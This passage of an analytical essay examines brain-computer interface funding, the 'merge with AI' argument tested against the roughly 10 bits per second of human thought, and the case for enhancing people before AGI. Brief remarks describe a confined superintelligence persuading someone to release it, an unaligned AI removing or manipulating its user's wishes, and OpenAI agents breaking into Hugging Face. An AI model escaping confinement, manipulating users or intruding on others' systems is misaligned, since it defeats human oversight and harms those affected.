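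Recent policy focuses more on building an industry. In 2025, seven Chinese government bodies set goals of achieving major technical breakthroughs in brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) by 2027 and building two or three globally influential companies by 2030. The Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–30 five-year plan list BCIs among the industries of the future, alongside AI for robots, fusion power and 6G. 金融界's *Neuralink估值突破420亿美元大关* (2026), a brokerage note that promotes the sector to investors, says a state venture fund has made BCIs one of its seven priorities. It also says Beijing has set aside 1 billion yuan for them in a city technology fund, and that public health insurance is beginning to cover some of the surgery.

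Private money has followed, with Chinese BCI companies raising more than 5 billion yuan in 36 deals in the first half of 2026, according to *成立半年融资近6亿元，超声脑机接口能否“弯道超车”* (钱, 2026). One of them, Gestala, raised 570 million yuan within about six months of its founding to develop an ultrasound device, initially for chronic pain. Its founder, Peng Lei, pointed out that Neuralink had spent ten years and a billion dollars without earning revenue, yet investors valued it at $12 billion. Musk's success in raising money for Neuralink seems to help its competitors raise money too.

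State funding, like cheaper computing, can advance AI and BCIs at once, so none of this shows that the two speed each other up in China. Brain-inspired AI also remains a minority approach there, and China's best-known language models are based on the transformer, as American ones are.

The United States has had similar ambitions but has divided them among separate agencies. In 2016, IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, began Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks, a programme of about $100 million that funded the map of mouse visual cortex in the hope of improving machine learning. DARPA, the military's research agency, announced in 2019 that it would fund six teams to develop BCIs that healthy soldiers could use without surgery. More recently, the health research agency ARPA-H awarded up to $41.3 million to a project led by the Salk Institute to develop ultrasound-sensitive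 proteins for treating disease. Merge might benefit from any progress on getting such proteins into the brain. The annual budget of the BRAIN Initiative, the main American programme for neuroscience tools, fell from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in 2025.

The European Union spent about €600 million on the Human Brain Project between 2013 and 2023. The project funded brain simulation, brain maps and brain-inspired computers, so it linked neuroscience and computing much as China's project does, but implants were not its main purpose. In Britain, the research agency ARIA has a £69 million programme for new brain interfaces and also funded a hospital trial of Forest Neurotech's ultrasound device. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Merge began as an internal project at Forest, so public and charitable money supported this line of research before OpenAI did.

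### How unequal the funding is

The 2026 BCI funding rounds in PL Neuro's index add up to at least $1.8 billion. The true total is higher, because this sum leaves out Oman's investment in Neuralink and about $210 million that StairMed reportedly raised late in the year. *Fortune* reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion in capital spending for 2026. That is up to about $2 billion a day, more than the index's BCI total for the whole year.

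| Funding | Amount | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Merge's seed round | $252 million | 3 hours |
| BCI rounds in 2026 | $1.8 billion | 22 hours |
| All BCI funding in the index, since 2011 | $4.3 billion | 2 days |
| xAI's January 2026 round | $20 billion | 10 days |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the four companies' spending is on equipment and includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, while BCI companies spend mostly on staff and trials. Comparing investment raised avoids this problem, and the gap is still very large: in January 2026, xAI raised about 16 times as much in one round as Neuralink has raised in its history.

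Because of this imbalance, AI money can affect BCIs much more than the reverse. If the four companies moved 0.1 percent of their capital spending into BCIs, the field's 2026 funding would rise by about 40 percent. Moving all BCI funding into AI would add only about 0.25 percent to the four companies' capital spending.

AI money hasn't yet transformed the field, though. Merge accounts for about 14 percent of the 2026 total. The two companies that raised almost half of it are developing medical devices, and investors could have backed both without any view about AGI. Science Corporation raised $630 million over two rounds. *Science Corporation valued at $3.5B after $400M round* (Technopolis News, 2026) describes its main product as a chip that restores some sight to people with macular degeneration and is already on sale in Germany. Precision Neuroscience, which makes brain implants, raised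 $250 million in a round co-led by the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman (Dina, *'The brain can recover': Ackman backs Precision Neuroscience*, 2026).

Some companies present brain technology as an AI business. *A Face ID pioneer's NeuroAI startup raises $52M* (Dina, 2026) describes Hemispheric, which is building a 6-billion-parameter model to read brain signals without surgery. It is hard to tell how much of its funding depended on the AI label, because the company might have found other investors for a conventional medical device.

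### Whether AI takes people and money away

AI companies can easily outbid BCI companies for some of the same engineers. In 2025, Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The $400 million round raised by Science Corporation, a BCI company, would pay for four such bonuses. People who build decoders are probably the most likely to leave, since their skills transfer well to AI. Surgeons and electrode designers have much less reason to move.

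Some people have moved from AI into neurotechnology. Bashkansky resigned from OpenAI in July 2026 and started the next day at Conduit, a company that trains models to turn non-invasive brain recordings into text. One of Conduit's co-founders had gone into neurotechnology after reading Musk's 2017 interview. In September, the futurist Ray Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, which is developing a nanoparticle-based interface (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). These are individual cases, and nobody seems to have counted how many people move in each direction.

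BCI funding in the index rose from about $1 billion in 2025 to at least $1.8 billion in 2026, while AI spending was also rising steeply. So AI spending hasn't stopped BCI companies from raising more money, although they might have raised even more if investors had had fewer AI companies to choose from. BCI companies that rely on fortunes made in AI could also lose funding in an AI crash, even if their own trials were going well.

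## Whether a brain link could let people keep pace with AI

Musk and Altman have justified brain-computer interfaces by arguing that people should merge with AI so that it doesn't leave them behind. The argument is usually that people fall behind because they exchange information with computers too slowly, so a fast enough link would let them use an AI's abilities as their own and stay in charge of it.

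### The merge argument

Musk's argument starts from how slowly people type. Typing out an idea can take a minute, while a computer can send the same text almost instantly. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes him as saying that "we have a bandwidth problem" and that Neuralink's long-term purpose is to let people be "symbiotic with AI". In July 2020 he gave the company's mission statement as "If you can't beat em, join em", according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse*.

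He has also described what joining would feel like. niplav's *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* quotes the blogger Tim Urban's account of his view. People already have a limbic system, which produces hunger and other drives, and a cortex, which does most of their thinking, and they experience both as themselves. With a good enough link, an AI would become a third layer. When it solved a problem, the user would feel that they had solved it themselves.

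Altman's 2017 essay, "The Merge", is more about conflict than speed. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* quotes his argument that two species can't both be dominant, so people and machines should form one team. Otherwise, in a line that The Nation (2026) criticises, people might be only "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one) and then fade away. His more recent idea is milder. eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech* reports that he wouldn't have anything sewn to his brain, but would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond. He suggested that the device might be "read-only", which would make it more like a better keyboard than a third layer of the mind, because the answers would still reach him through his eyes or ears.

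The AI entrepreneur Trent McConaghy has the most complete plan, which he calls bci/acc, short for brain-computer interface (BCI) accelerationism. In early 2024, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, he put superintelligence three to ten years away and said that people would then be to AI as ants are to people. He thought a slowdown would fail if even one country or company kept going, and that a confined superintelligence would talk somebody into letting it out. He was more sympathetic to spreading powerful AI widely so that many AIs could keep one another in check, but he objects in his slides, *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, that this wouldn't stop AI from overtaking people. He thinks people should run partly on silicon too, because chips, unlike brains, keep improving.

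In McConaghy's plan, a computer would serve as a second brain, with at least 100 times the storage and computing power of the biological one. The link would have to be fast, because the user could benefit only as fast as the two brains exchanged information. McConaghy also thinks a fast link would make the AI safer. Companies already use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it, and a brain link could let each user correct their own AI continuously.

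He would start with products that need no surgery, such as glasses that send silent messages or search a recording of the wearer's past. He expects that once millions of people use them, demand for faster connections will make implants and gene therapy acceptable. Rutt, the show's host, couldn't see why anyone with a phone would wear a headset to send slow text messages.

The argument for merging with AI is strongest if McConaghy is right that nobody will slow AI down. People who can't stop a more capable competitor might do better by sharing its abilities, and they would then gain from each later improvement in AI. The newsletter Hyperdimensional similarly predicts that governments will let AI development continue, and suggests that people may need an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" to keep their collective grasp on the world.

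### Ten bits per second

A faster link helps only if people have more to send than they can say or type. Zheng and Meister, of the California Institute of Technology, reviewed most of a century of measurements and concluded that people process about 10 bits per second in almost any task.

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. To measure someone's rate, a researcher works out how uncertain an observer would be about what that person will do in the next second. In an interview with The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, the researchers explained that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in that time. Ten yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility from 1,024, so that is about 10 bits. When some actions are likelier than others, the uncertainty H is

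H = −Σ p · log₂ p

where p is the probability of each action. A choice between two equally likely actions carries 1 bit, but if one of them has a 90 percent chance, the choice carries only 0.47. The calculation includes only differences that matter to the task. Hitting a key slightly harder doesn't change the text, so it adds nothing.

An expert typist copies 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. If the keyboard had 32 equally likely keys, each character would carry 5 bits and the typist's rate would be 50 bits per second. But English is very predictable, and anyone who has read "keyboar" knows the next letter. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that English carries only about 1 bit per character. The typist's rate is therefore

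2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters, which suggests that they depend on this predictability.

The same conversion works for speech and for implants that produce text:

| Activity | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Reading English | 28–45 characters a second | 28–45 |
| Speaking at a comfortable pace | 160 words a minute | 13 |
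| Expert typing | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Speech implant on the brain's surface | 78 words a minute | 6.5 |
| T12's speech implant | 62 words a minute | 5.2 |
| Casey's speech implant at home | 56 words a minute | 4.7 |
| Handwriting implant (2021) | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Casey's head-controlled mouse | under 7 words a minute | under 0.6 |

The figures for the implants don't account for errors. Counting only correct words would lower the surface implant's rate to 4.9 bits per second and T12's to 3.9. Cursor control can score higher. In 2024, Neuralink reported 8 bits per second for Noland Arbaugh in a game of clicking squares on a grid, compared with about 10 for its engineers using a mouse. But that score is calculated as if every square were equally likely, so it isn't directly comparable with the rates for English, which is more predictable.

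The senses take in far more than this. Zheng and Meister estimate that each of the eye's 6 million cones, which are light-detecting cells, can transmit about 270 bits per second, or about 1.6 billion in total. The optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million bits per second to the brain. Behaviour therefore uses roughly one bit for every 100 million the senses collect, and nobody knows quite why the brain discards so much.

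This evidence doesn't rule out Musk's explanation that people think faster than their fingers can move. Blindfolded Rubik's cube contests, in which a competitor studies the scrambled cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory, are a better test. Identifying one of the cube's possible arrangements takes about 65 bits. In one record solve of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds looking, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Competitors tend to spend about as long looking at the cube as turning it. If their hands were the main limit, looking should take much less time than turning.

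Competitors in memory contests reach similar rates. One champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards at 18 bits per second, and another memorised binary digits at 5 bits per second. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes connected them, and say he could use a telephone instead.

### Objections to the estimate

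Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, argues in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that bodies do far more than these tests measure. He considers 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, sampled ten times a second. Describing a person's posture this way takes about 465 bits per second (14 × log₂ 10 × 10). However, this assumes that every joint moves independently and unpredictably. Real joints don't, so the figure reflects the range of postures a body could adopt more than the number a mind chooses between.

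Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that keep people upright and walking, and that including them would raise it a lot. But he called the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight", and conscious thought matters most to the merge argument.

Angle's other objection is about experience. He imagines a carnival game in which a player shoots a basketball into the left hoop on seeing a cat and the right hoop on seeing a dog. The decision carries one bit, but the player also sees the picture, feels the ball and adjusts the throw. A paralysed person who told a robot "left" would make the same decision and miss most of the fun. That is a good reason to build high-capacity implants, which Angle's company promotes, for people who have lost movement or sight, but it doesn't show that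 a healthy person could think faster with one.

The estimate of 10 bits per second is also rough. A study of 17 languages put speech at 39 bits per second, partly because it accounted for less of the predictability in language. People can briefly recognise objects at 30 to 50 bits per second. Zheng and Meister say that many of their figures could be off by a factor of two.

People may have a faster stream of thought that no test has measured. Zheng and Meister call this an illusion, like the feeling that the whole visual field is sharp when only its centre is. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, treats it as an open empirical question, because all the measurements depend on behaviour. But even if thought ran at 50 bits per second, a perfect link would be only about four times as fast as speech.

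Thinking many thoughts at once would be a much bigger change. Meister told Scientific American that it is "a deep mystery" why people can't do this. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador suspects that neural engineering may never get around this limit.

### What more electrodes would add

Jiang separates three quantities that are often all called "bandwidth": how much an implant records, how much of that a decoder can interpret, and how much the user chooses to express. Casey's implant records 25,600 numbers a second and produces less than 5 bits per second of text. In 2025, Paradromics reported reading more than 200 bits per second from implants in sheep by decoding which tones the animals were hearing. That figure measures the hardware, not how fast an animal can express itself, because the sheep weren't communicating anything.

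Extra recording capacity is still useful. Angle compares it to the resolution of a speed camera, which must be high enough to read a number plate even though the plate has only a few characters. More electrodes could bring Casey closer to ordinary speech, but healthy people can already speak that way.

Jiang also suggests why the brain might have no faster signal for a link to read. Mammals' brains have grown several thousandfold over evolution, but the frequencies of their brain rhythms have barely changed. One proposed reason is that muscles work at similar speeds in all mammals, so the brain's timing had to match theirs. If thinking evolved to control a body, bypassing the body wouldn't necessarily speed thinking up. This argument is speculative, and it wouldn't rule out modest gains.

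### The case that people would still fall behind

Bostrom rejected brain-computer interfaces as a path to superintelligence, and the ten-bit estimate mostly supports his reasons. According to *SRG 4*, he argued that implants carry substantial health risks and that the senses are already hard to improve on as a way of getting information into the brain. The optic nerve can carry about 100 million bits per second, but a reader uses at most about 45. A second optic nerve wouldn't make anyone read faster, because the limit is deeper in the brain.

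Bostrom also argued that each brain represents concepts in its own way, whereas computers can open each other's files because they use the same formats. One person's pattern of neural activity for "inflation" would mean nothing in someone else's brain, so downloading knowledge would require a translation for each user.

*Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for readers of their book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point about screens, which already deliver information to the brain in a form it can use. To do better than a screen, a device would have to connect new knowledge with what the user already believes and can do. They compare augmented people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, when Ford introduced the Model T. Somebody might eventually build a mechanical horse as fast as a racing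 car, but racing cars would come first, even if the horse's builders had a twenty-year head start.

They add that a partial understanding of how the brain stores knowledge might help AI researchers before it helped anyone with an implant. In that case, work meant to help people keep pace with AI would speed up AI development.

The horse comparison is right about timing but leaves out politics. Unlike horses, which had no say in whether anyone built cars, people can still decide how fast to develop AI. They can also own machines and direct them without matching their abilities, if the machines follow instructions.

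Shulman objects that the limit is thinking speed, not communication. A helpful advanced AI would already understand its user very well through speech, so a merge would add little. If nobody trusted the AI, giving it access to someone's brain would be very dangerous. He expects the available enhancements to let people keep up with AGI for a few weeks or months at most, because AI would keep improving while brains stayed much the same.

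niplav puts the problem as one of constant factors. If a brain link makes people twice as good at supervising an AI, the advantage disappears when the AI becomes twice as capable. If AI capability doubles about every four months, as METR's measure of software tasks suggests, the link would buy only four months.

The gap widens as the number of AIs grows. Suppose 1,000 AI agents each write 50 words a second, and the person in charge reads 5. That person can read one word in every 10,000. An implant that doubled their reading speed would raise this to one in 5,000. Using another AI to summarise the agents' work would help much more and wouldn't require surgery.

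### Writing to the brain

A defender of merging could reply that these objections are mostly about faster communication, and that an implant might improve thinking itself. niplav suggests that an implant could expand a person's working memory from 7 items to 11. That could help with reasoning in a way that a screen can't, since a screen can display more items but the user still has to think about them together.

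The nearest evidence again comes from people with epilepsy. In 2018, Hampson and colleagues identified the firing patterns in each patient's hippocampus that accompanied successful remembering, then stimulated the hippocampus with those patterns during memory tests. Performance improved by about a third. But the stimulation used patterns from the patient's own brain to help store something the patient had just seen, and didn't put new knowledge into anyone's memory.

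Skills would be harder still to transfer, because playing the piano, for example, depends on the size and strength of the pianist's hands, the timing of their muscles and years of correcting mistakes by ear. Jiang argues that copying activity from a pianist's cortex into another person would work only if the activity also matched that person's body and experience. He thinks stimulation could plausibly speed up practice but not replace it. His argument is about physical skills, so it doesn't settle whether an implant could write purely factual knowledge into the brain.

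### Links within and between brains

In *Prosthetic connectivity*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) proposes linking parts of the brain to each other instead of linking the brain to a computer. One electrode would detect when a neuron fired and, by wire or radio, trigger another electrode to stimulate neurons in a distant part of the brain. Long-range wiring already makes up more than half of the cerebrum, so lack of room may have limited how much of it evolved. Artificial connections might get around that limit.

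He suggests that even tens of thousands of connections might matter if they joined brain areas that previously had few or no links between them. For example, signals from the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, could go to the visual cortex. The visual cortex is very good at finding patterns in images, and it might learn to find patterns in the person's own thoughts. An implant could also record the brain activity that accompanied a useful train of thought and replay it later.

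Animal experiments show that the basic mechanism can work. In 2006, Jackson, Mavoori and Fetz gave monkeys an implant that stimulated one spot in the motor cortex whenever a neuron at a second spot fired. After a day or more, the second spot controlled movement differently, and the change lasted for over a week. In 2013, Guggenmos and colleagues used a similar link to bypass an injury in rats' brains, and the rats largely recovered their ability to reach for food. Both experiments involved movement, and neither made a healthy animal more intelligent.

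Benson-Tilsen lists many obstacles himself. The brain may already have all the connections it can use. Electrodes are much cruder than synapses, the meaning of a recorded pattern may change over time, and inserting millions of electrodes might destroy too many neurons. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, while the main bundle connecting the two halves of the brain has more than 200 million fibres. If the number of electrodes doubled every 5.2 years, as the number of neurons scientists can record with them has, it would take about 22 years to reach 20,000 electrodes and about 52 years to reach a million. AI might shorten both periods, but a brain link is more promising as long-term augmentation than as a way to keep up with AI in the next few years.

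Links between brains are at an even earlier stage. In 2019, researchers at the University of Washington connected three people playing a game like Tetris. Two of them could see where a falling block had to go, and each voted on whether to rotate it by looking at one of two flickering lights. EEG caps detected the votes, and magnetic pulses passed them to the third player as flashes of light. The groups chose correctly 81 percent of the time, but speaking would have been faster and more reliable.

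Two linked brains might learn to interpret each other's signals, as regions of one brain do, which would partly answer Bostrom's objection about formats. But they would need a long period of training, and Benson-Tilsen himself says the result might not be much more interesting than talking.

Small gains could be worth more if AI slowed down. If AI capability doubled every four years instead of every four months, a twofold improvement in people would offset AI's progress for twelve times as long. Yudkowsky and Soares support augmenting people for this kind of reason, but insist that it can't replace a halt to AI research. This argument doesn't help McConaghy's plan, which assumes that a slowdown is impossible.

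### Who would be in control

McConaghy's slides show the silicon part of a person growing from much weaker than the brain to much stronger. McConaghy says "it's all still you", because a bicycle or a keyboard also comes to feel like part of the person using it. But a bicycle has no plans of its own, while a silicon part stronger than the brain might. In chess teams that paired a person with a program, the person eventually contributed little except mistakes. This was a milder form of the problem, because the program was only trying to win the game.

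Musk's comparison with the limbic system helps his case more. The cortex is more intelligent than the older parts of the brain, yet it spends much of its time serving their drives, so a more intelligent system can serve a less intelligent one. But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together, and neither can survive without the other. niplav objects that the limbic system, unlike an unaligned AI, isn't a more intelligent planner with different goals. Such an AI would have a reason to remove the human's influence, because the human could interfere with its plans.

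Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, expresses the limits of human control as a simple model. It assumes that whatever makes a person's consent valid has to happen in the brain. Let B be the brain's processing capacity and F the flow of information between brain and machine. The capacity for valid consent is then

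C = g(B, F), with F ≤ B

where g rises with both. Since F can't exceed B, C can't exceed g(B, B), however powerful the machine becomes. The result follows almost directly from the assumption, so it doesn't prove much by itself. It does show why adding computing power to the machine wouldn't help its owner supervise it.

At 10 bits per second, a person could make at most 576,000 yes-or-no decisions in a sixteen-hour day. If the machine made a million decisions a second, its owner could settle only one in 100,000 of them. The owner might still keep control, just as a company's board can approve a takeover with a single vote and leave thousands of details to its staff. But the board needs honest information and staff who obey when it votes no, and neither depends much on how fast the directors can vote.

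McConaghy hopes that constant feedback from the brain would keep the machine doing what the user wants. But this feedback, like the error signals used with robots, could correct only the mistakes the user noticed. Reading more of the brain also creates a problem because, as Jiang points out, a decoder might pick up a word the user considered and rejected, or an action they had decided against. Asking the user to confirm everything would slow the system back down to the speed of human decisions, but without confirmation it would act on guesses about what the user wanted.

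The seamless experience Musk describes could make this worse. If the AI's ideas feel exactly like the user's own, the user can't tell which ones to check. There is some evidence that brain stimulation can produce this feeling. In 2009, Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the parietal cortex of patients awake during brain surgery. Some felt a strong desire to move, and with a stronger current they believed they had moved when they hadn't. An AI that could write to the brain might change what its user wanted, and the user might then sincerely approve of the result.

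A read-only device, which Altman said he might prefer, would remove that danger, though an AI can still manipulate people through words. In his 2017 essay, Altman wrote that the merge had already begun because "our phones control us", according to Dazed's *Braaains*. If phones are an early example of merging, they give little reason to think that merging would keep people in control.

The company that runs the machine would also have power over the merged system. The company could change the AI's behaviour in an update, raise the price or go out of business. Zheng and Meister mention people left with abandoned retinal implants when the manufacturers closed. Someone who relied on a machine for most of their thinking would lose much more if the company closed.

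McConaghy expects people eventually to move from a combination of brain and silicon to silicon alone. If the machine had taken on its owner's goals by then, something of that person might survive the change. Otherwise, giving up the brain would remove the only part of the system that still had those goals.

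## The case for enhancing people before building AGI

Even if enhancement can't let people keep up with AI, it might help them make AI safe if it comes before AGI. Enhanced people would work on alignment, the problem of making a very capable AI reliably pursue goals that are good for people. Some researchers think that getting alignment wrong could kill everyone, and that nobody alive is clever enough to be confident of getting it right. These researchers want human enhancement to come before AGI, and some want AI research to stop until people have been enhanced.

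### Choosing which technology comes first

Bostrom named this kind of strategy "differential technological development" in 2002. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies" (quoted in Nielsen, 2024, *Notes on Differential Technological Development*). Bostrom doubted that anyone could fully ban a technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could influence which technologies came first. He listed intelligence augmentation among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously, because it could make people smarter individually and collectively.

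Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. A ban, like a lock, can be worth having even if it won't stop the most determined people. Public opposition seems to have stopped or greatly delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop, even without an outright ban.

Nielsen's main criticism is that people can't agree on which technologies are protective. Bostrom's 2002 list included surveillance and superintelligence, the second of which he hoped would reduce the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen has heard well-informed people call BCIs obviously protective, because they might put people on a more equal footing with AI. Others have told him that BCIs are obviously dangerous, because companies and governments could use them to control people. He also objects that the strategy responds to the dangers of technology with more technology, which gives more power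 to the people who build it.

The order in which technologies arrive could still matter a great deal, but supporters of enhancement have to explain how it would lower the risk from AI, especially if it also speeds up AI development.

### When waiting helps

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a particular situation, and it adds up over time. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from a transition, such as the creation of superintelligence. Taking longer over the transition doesn't in itself make it safer or more dangerous.

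Suppose that war, pandemics and natural disasters together have a 0.1 percent chance of destroying civilisation each year (the state risk), and that building superintelligence now has a 20 percent chance of doing so (the step risk). Waiting ten years adds about one percentage point of state risk. The wait is worthwhile only if people use the time to lower the step risk to 19 percent or less.

According to *Superintelligence 27*, notes from a reading group on Bostrom's book, Bostrom considers the state risks of waiting low compared with the step risk from AI. On that view, the speed of AI development matters mostly because it affects how well prepared people are when superintelligence arrives.

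### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that smarter people would bring machine intelligence sooner but would also make faster progress on the control problem, his term for keeping a superintelligence from doing harm. If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen in the same order, only earlier. The case for enhancing people first therefore depends on enhancement speeding up safety work more than it speeds up AI development.

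Bostrom thinks enhancing people first would help them make a superintelligence safe. People solve some problems by trial and error and others by foresight. Making a superintelligence safe depends unusually heavily on foresight, because one that escaped control might not leave anyone a second chance. Greater cognitive ability should improve foresight more than trial and error, since smarter people still have to wait for experiments to finish.

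Suppose, for illustration, that unenhanced people would build superintelligence in 40 years and learn to control it in 50. If enhancement made both kinds of work 25 percent faster from the start, superintelligence would arrive in 32 years and the means of controlling it in 40, which is still too late. For control to come first, enhancement would have to speed up safety work more than 1.25 times as much as AI work. If enhancement arrived in year 20, AI would have 20 years of work left and safety 30, so the ratio would have to exceed 1.5. If it arrived in year 35, AI would have 5 years left and safety 15, so the ratio would have to exceed 3.

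### Testing the premises

Safety researchers can learn by trial and error to some extent, because AI companies learn a lot from the failures of systems too weak to do lasting damage. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI could still pause training. People disagree about how well such lessons would apply to a system that could overpower its makers. Benson-Tilsen, who proposed linking parts of the brain with electrodes, argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025; HIA stands for human intelligence amplification) that people who want a safe AGI get only one attempt, while people who just want a powerful one can fail and try again. If the lessons do apply, safety researchers can rely on experiments much as other AI researchers do, and enhancement favours safety less.

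Some evidence suggests that ability improves foresight. Mathematical Olympiad scores predict later output in mathematics, which depends much more on reasoning than on experiments. AI research also needs computing power, which greater intelligence can't fully replace. But *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen's list of ways his own project might do harm, gives reasons for doubt. Alignment research is hard to divide among many people, and one idea leads to the next less often than in ordinary AI research. Alignment research may also depend more on qualities that IQ tests don't measure.

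He separates "Red" AI research, which scales up proven methods with huge amounts of computing power, from "Blue" research, which looks for new approaches and may need only ordinary computers. Enhancement would probably speed up Blue research more, because Blue research depends on difficult ideas. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest if AGI mainly requires more computing power and engineering. If AGI requires a new idea, enhanced people might find it before they find a way to make AI safe.

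Enhancement might not speed up laws and treaties much either, because they depend on persuasion and negotiation as well as clever ideas. If safety needs governments to act, making AI researchers smarter could leave governments less time to do it.

Benson-Tilsen also uses a shortcut called the reversal test, which Bostrom helped devise. Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence happened to be the safest, so raising it would probably help. However, Benson-Tilsen also lists the objection that institutions have adapted to people as they are, and that a rapid change could weaken those institutions' ability to regulate dangerous technology. The reversal test therefore supports gradual enhancement more strongly than it supports the sudden arrival of a small group of geniuses.

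### Stopping AI first

Yudkowsky compared the two routes in a 2008 book chapter and at that time preferred to work on AI. He had considered human enhancement at the start of his career but didn't expect it to arrive soon enough to matter, because regulators might refuse to allow the experiments and even geniuses take years to learn a field. He also thought enhancement was dangerous, because changing a brain far beyond its natural design might drive a person insane. He compared enhancing a brain to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, which would be harder than building the 747 from scratch.

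He and Soares now want people to stop building more powerful AI and to invest in enhancement. They give their reasons in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another page for readers of their book. They think alignment is solvable, but that today's researchers are nowhere near solving it and can't reliably tell a real solution from one that merely seems right. Medieval alchemists had the same trouble, but their mistakes didn't threaten everyone.

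Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann would notice when they were fooling themselves. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it. The enhanced researchers would need to expect success only when they were going to succeed. They would then design a superintelligence whose workings they understood, instead of training one and hoping for the best. Yudkowsky and Soares are unsure that this would work, and they want people to explore other approaches too.

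Yudkowsky still worries about timing. He and Soares say the plan can't run alongside AI development, because the enhanced researchers would need years or decades and couldn't win a race. The plan therefore depends on halting AI development, but in 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that stopping a technology tended to require an impossible degree of unanimity.

Benson-Tilsen spent seven years researching alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), he concluded that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve the problem. He now works on enhancement through reprogenetics, which would let parents influence their children's genes.

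In *New cause area*, he calls a pause the top priority but says humanity still needs a permanent way out of the danger. In *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), he compares a pause without such a plan to bailing out a leaking boat without patching the hull. Enhanced people might solve alignment, but he thinks they could also help by finding a way to keep a ban in force, or by making progress on disease and poverty so that people had less reason to gamble on AGI.

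### When AGI might arrive

Some of the forecasts with the earliest dates come from the group that wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that this happens by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. This milestone comes before AGI, and the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

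The group's simplest model shows where such early dates come from. One forecaster estimates that AI now makes coding at AI companies twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder would make it 20 times as fast. The gain over working without AI would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, or about 4.2 doublings. If it doubles every five months, an Automated Coder would arrive in about 21 months, around spring 2028. That date depends heavily on the estimated gain and its growth rate. Both are based partly on reports from AI companies' own employees, and developers have badly overestimated in the past how much AI helped them.

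The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates. In April and May, the institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that costs at most five times as much as a person and outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation.

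The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures by the 80 percent chance that it happens this century gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065.

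The panel's definition of AGI is demanding, and people might not agree that AGI exists until some time after it's built. In addition, every forecaster tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. But the group was hand-picked, and FutureSearch (2026) notes that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions or update them.

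Benson-Tilsen doubts the early forecasts. He argues in his *FAQ* that today's models mostly reproduce skills from human data, learn inefficiently and are poor at inventing good new concepts. The mathematical problems that AI has solved this year make the last point harder to defend, though AI is still weak at choosing problems and learning from few examples. His argument gives more reason to be uncertain about when AGI will arrive than to believe it is far away.

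### How long a pause would have to last

Benson-Tilsen accepts that reprogenetics would be almost useless if AGI arrived within 15 years. A comment under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, apparently his own, estimates that $200 million to $1 billion could plausibly make strong genetic enhancement (something like 30 to 50 IQ points) technically possible in five to ten years. That estimate doesn't include the time the children would need to grow up.

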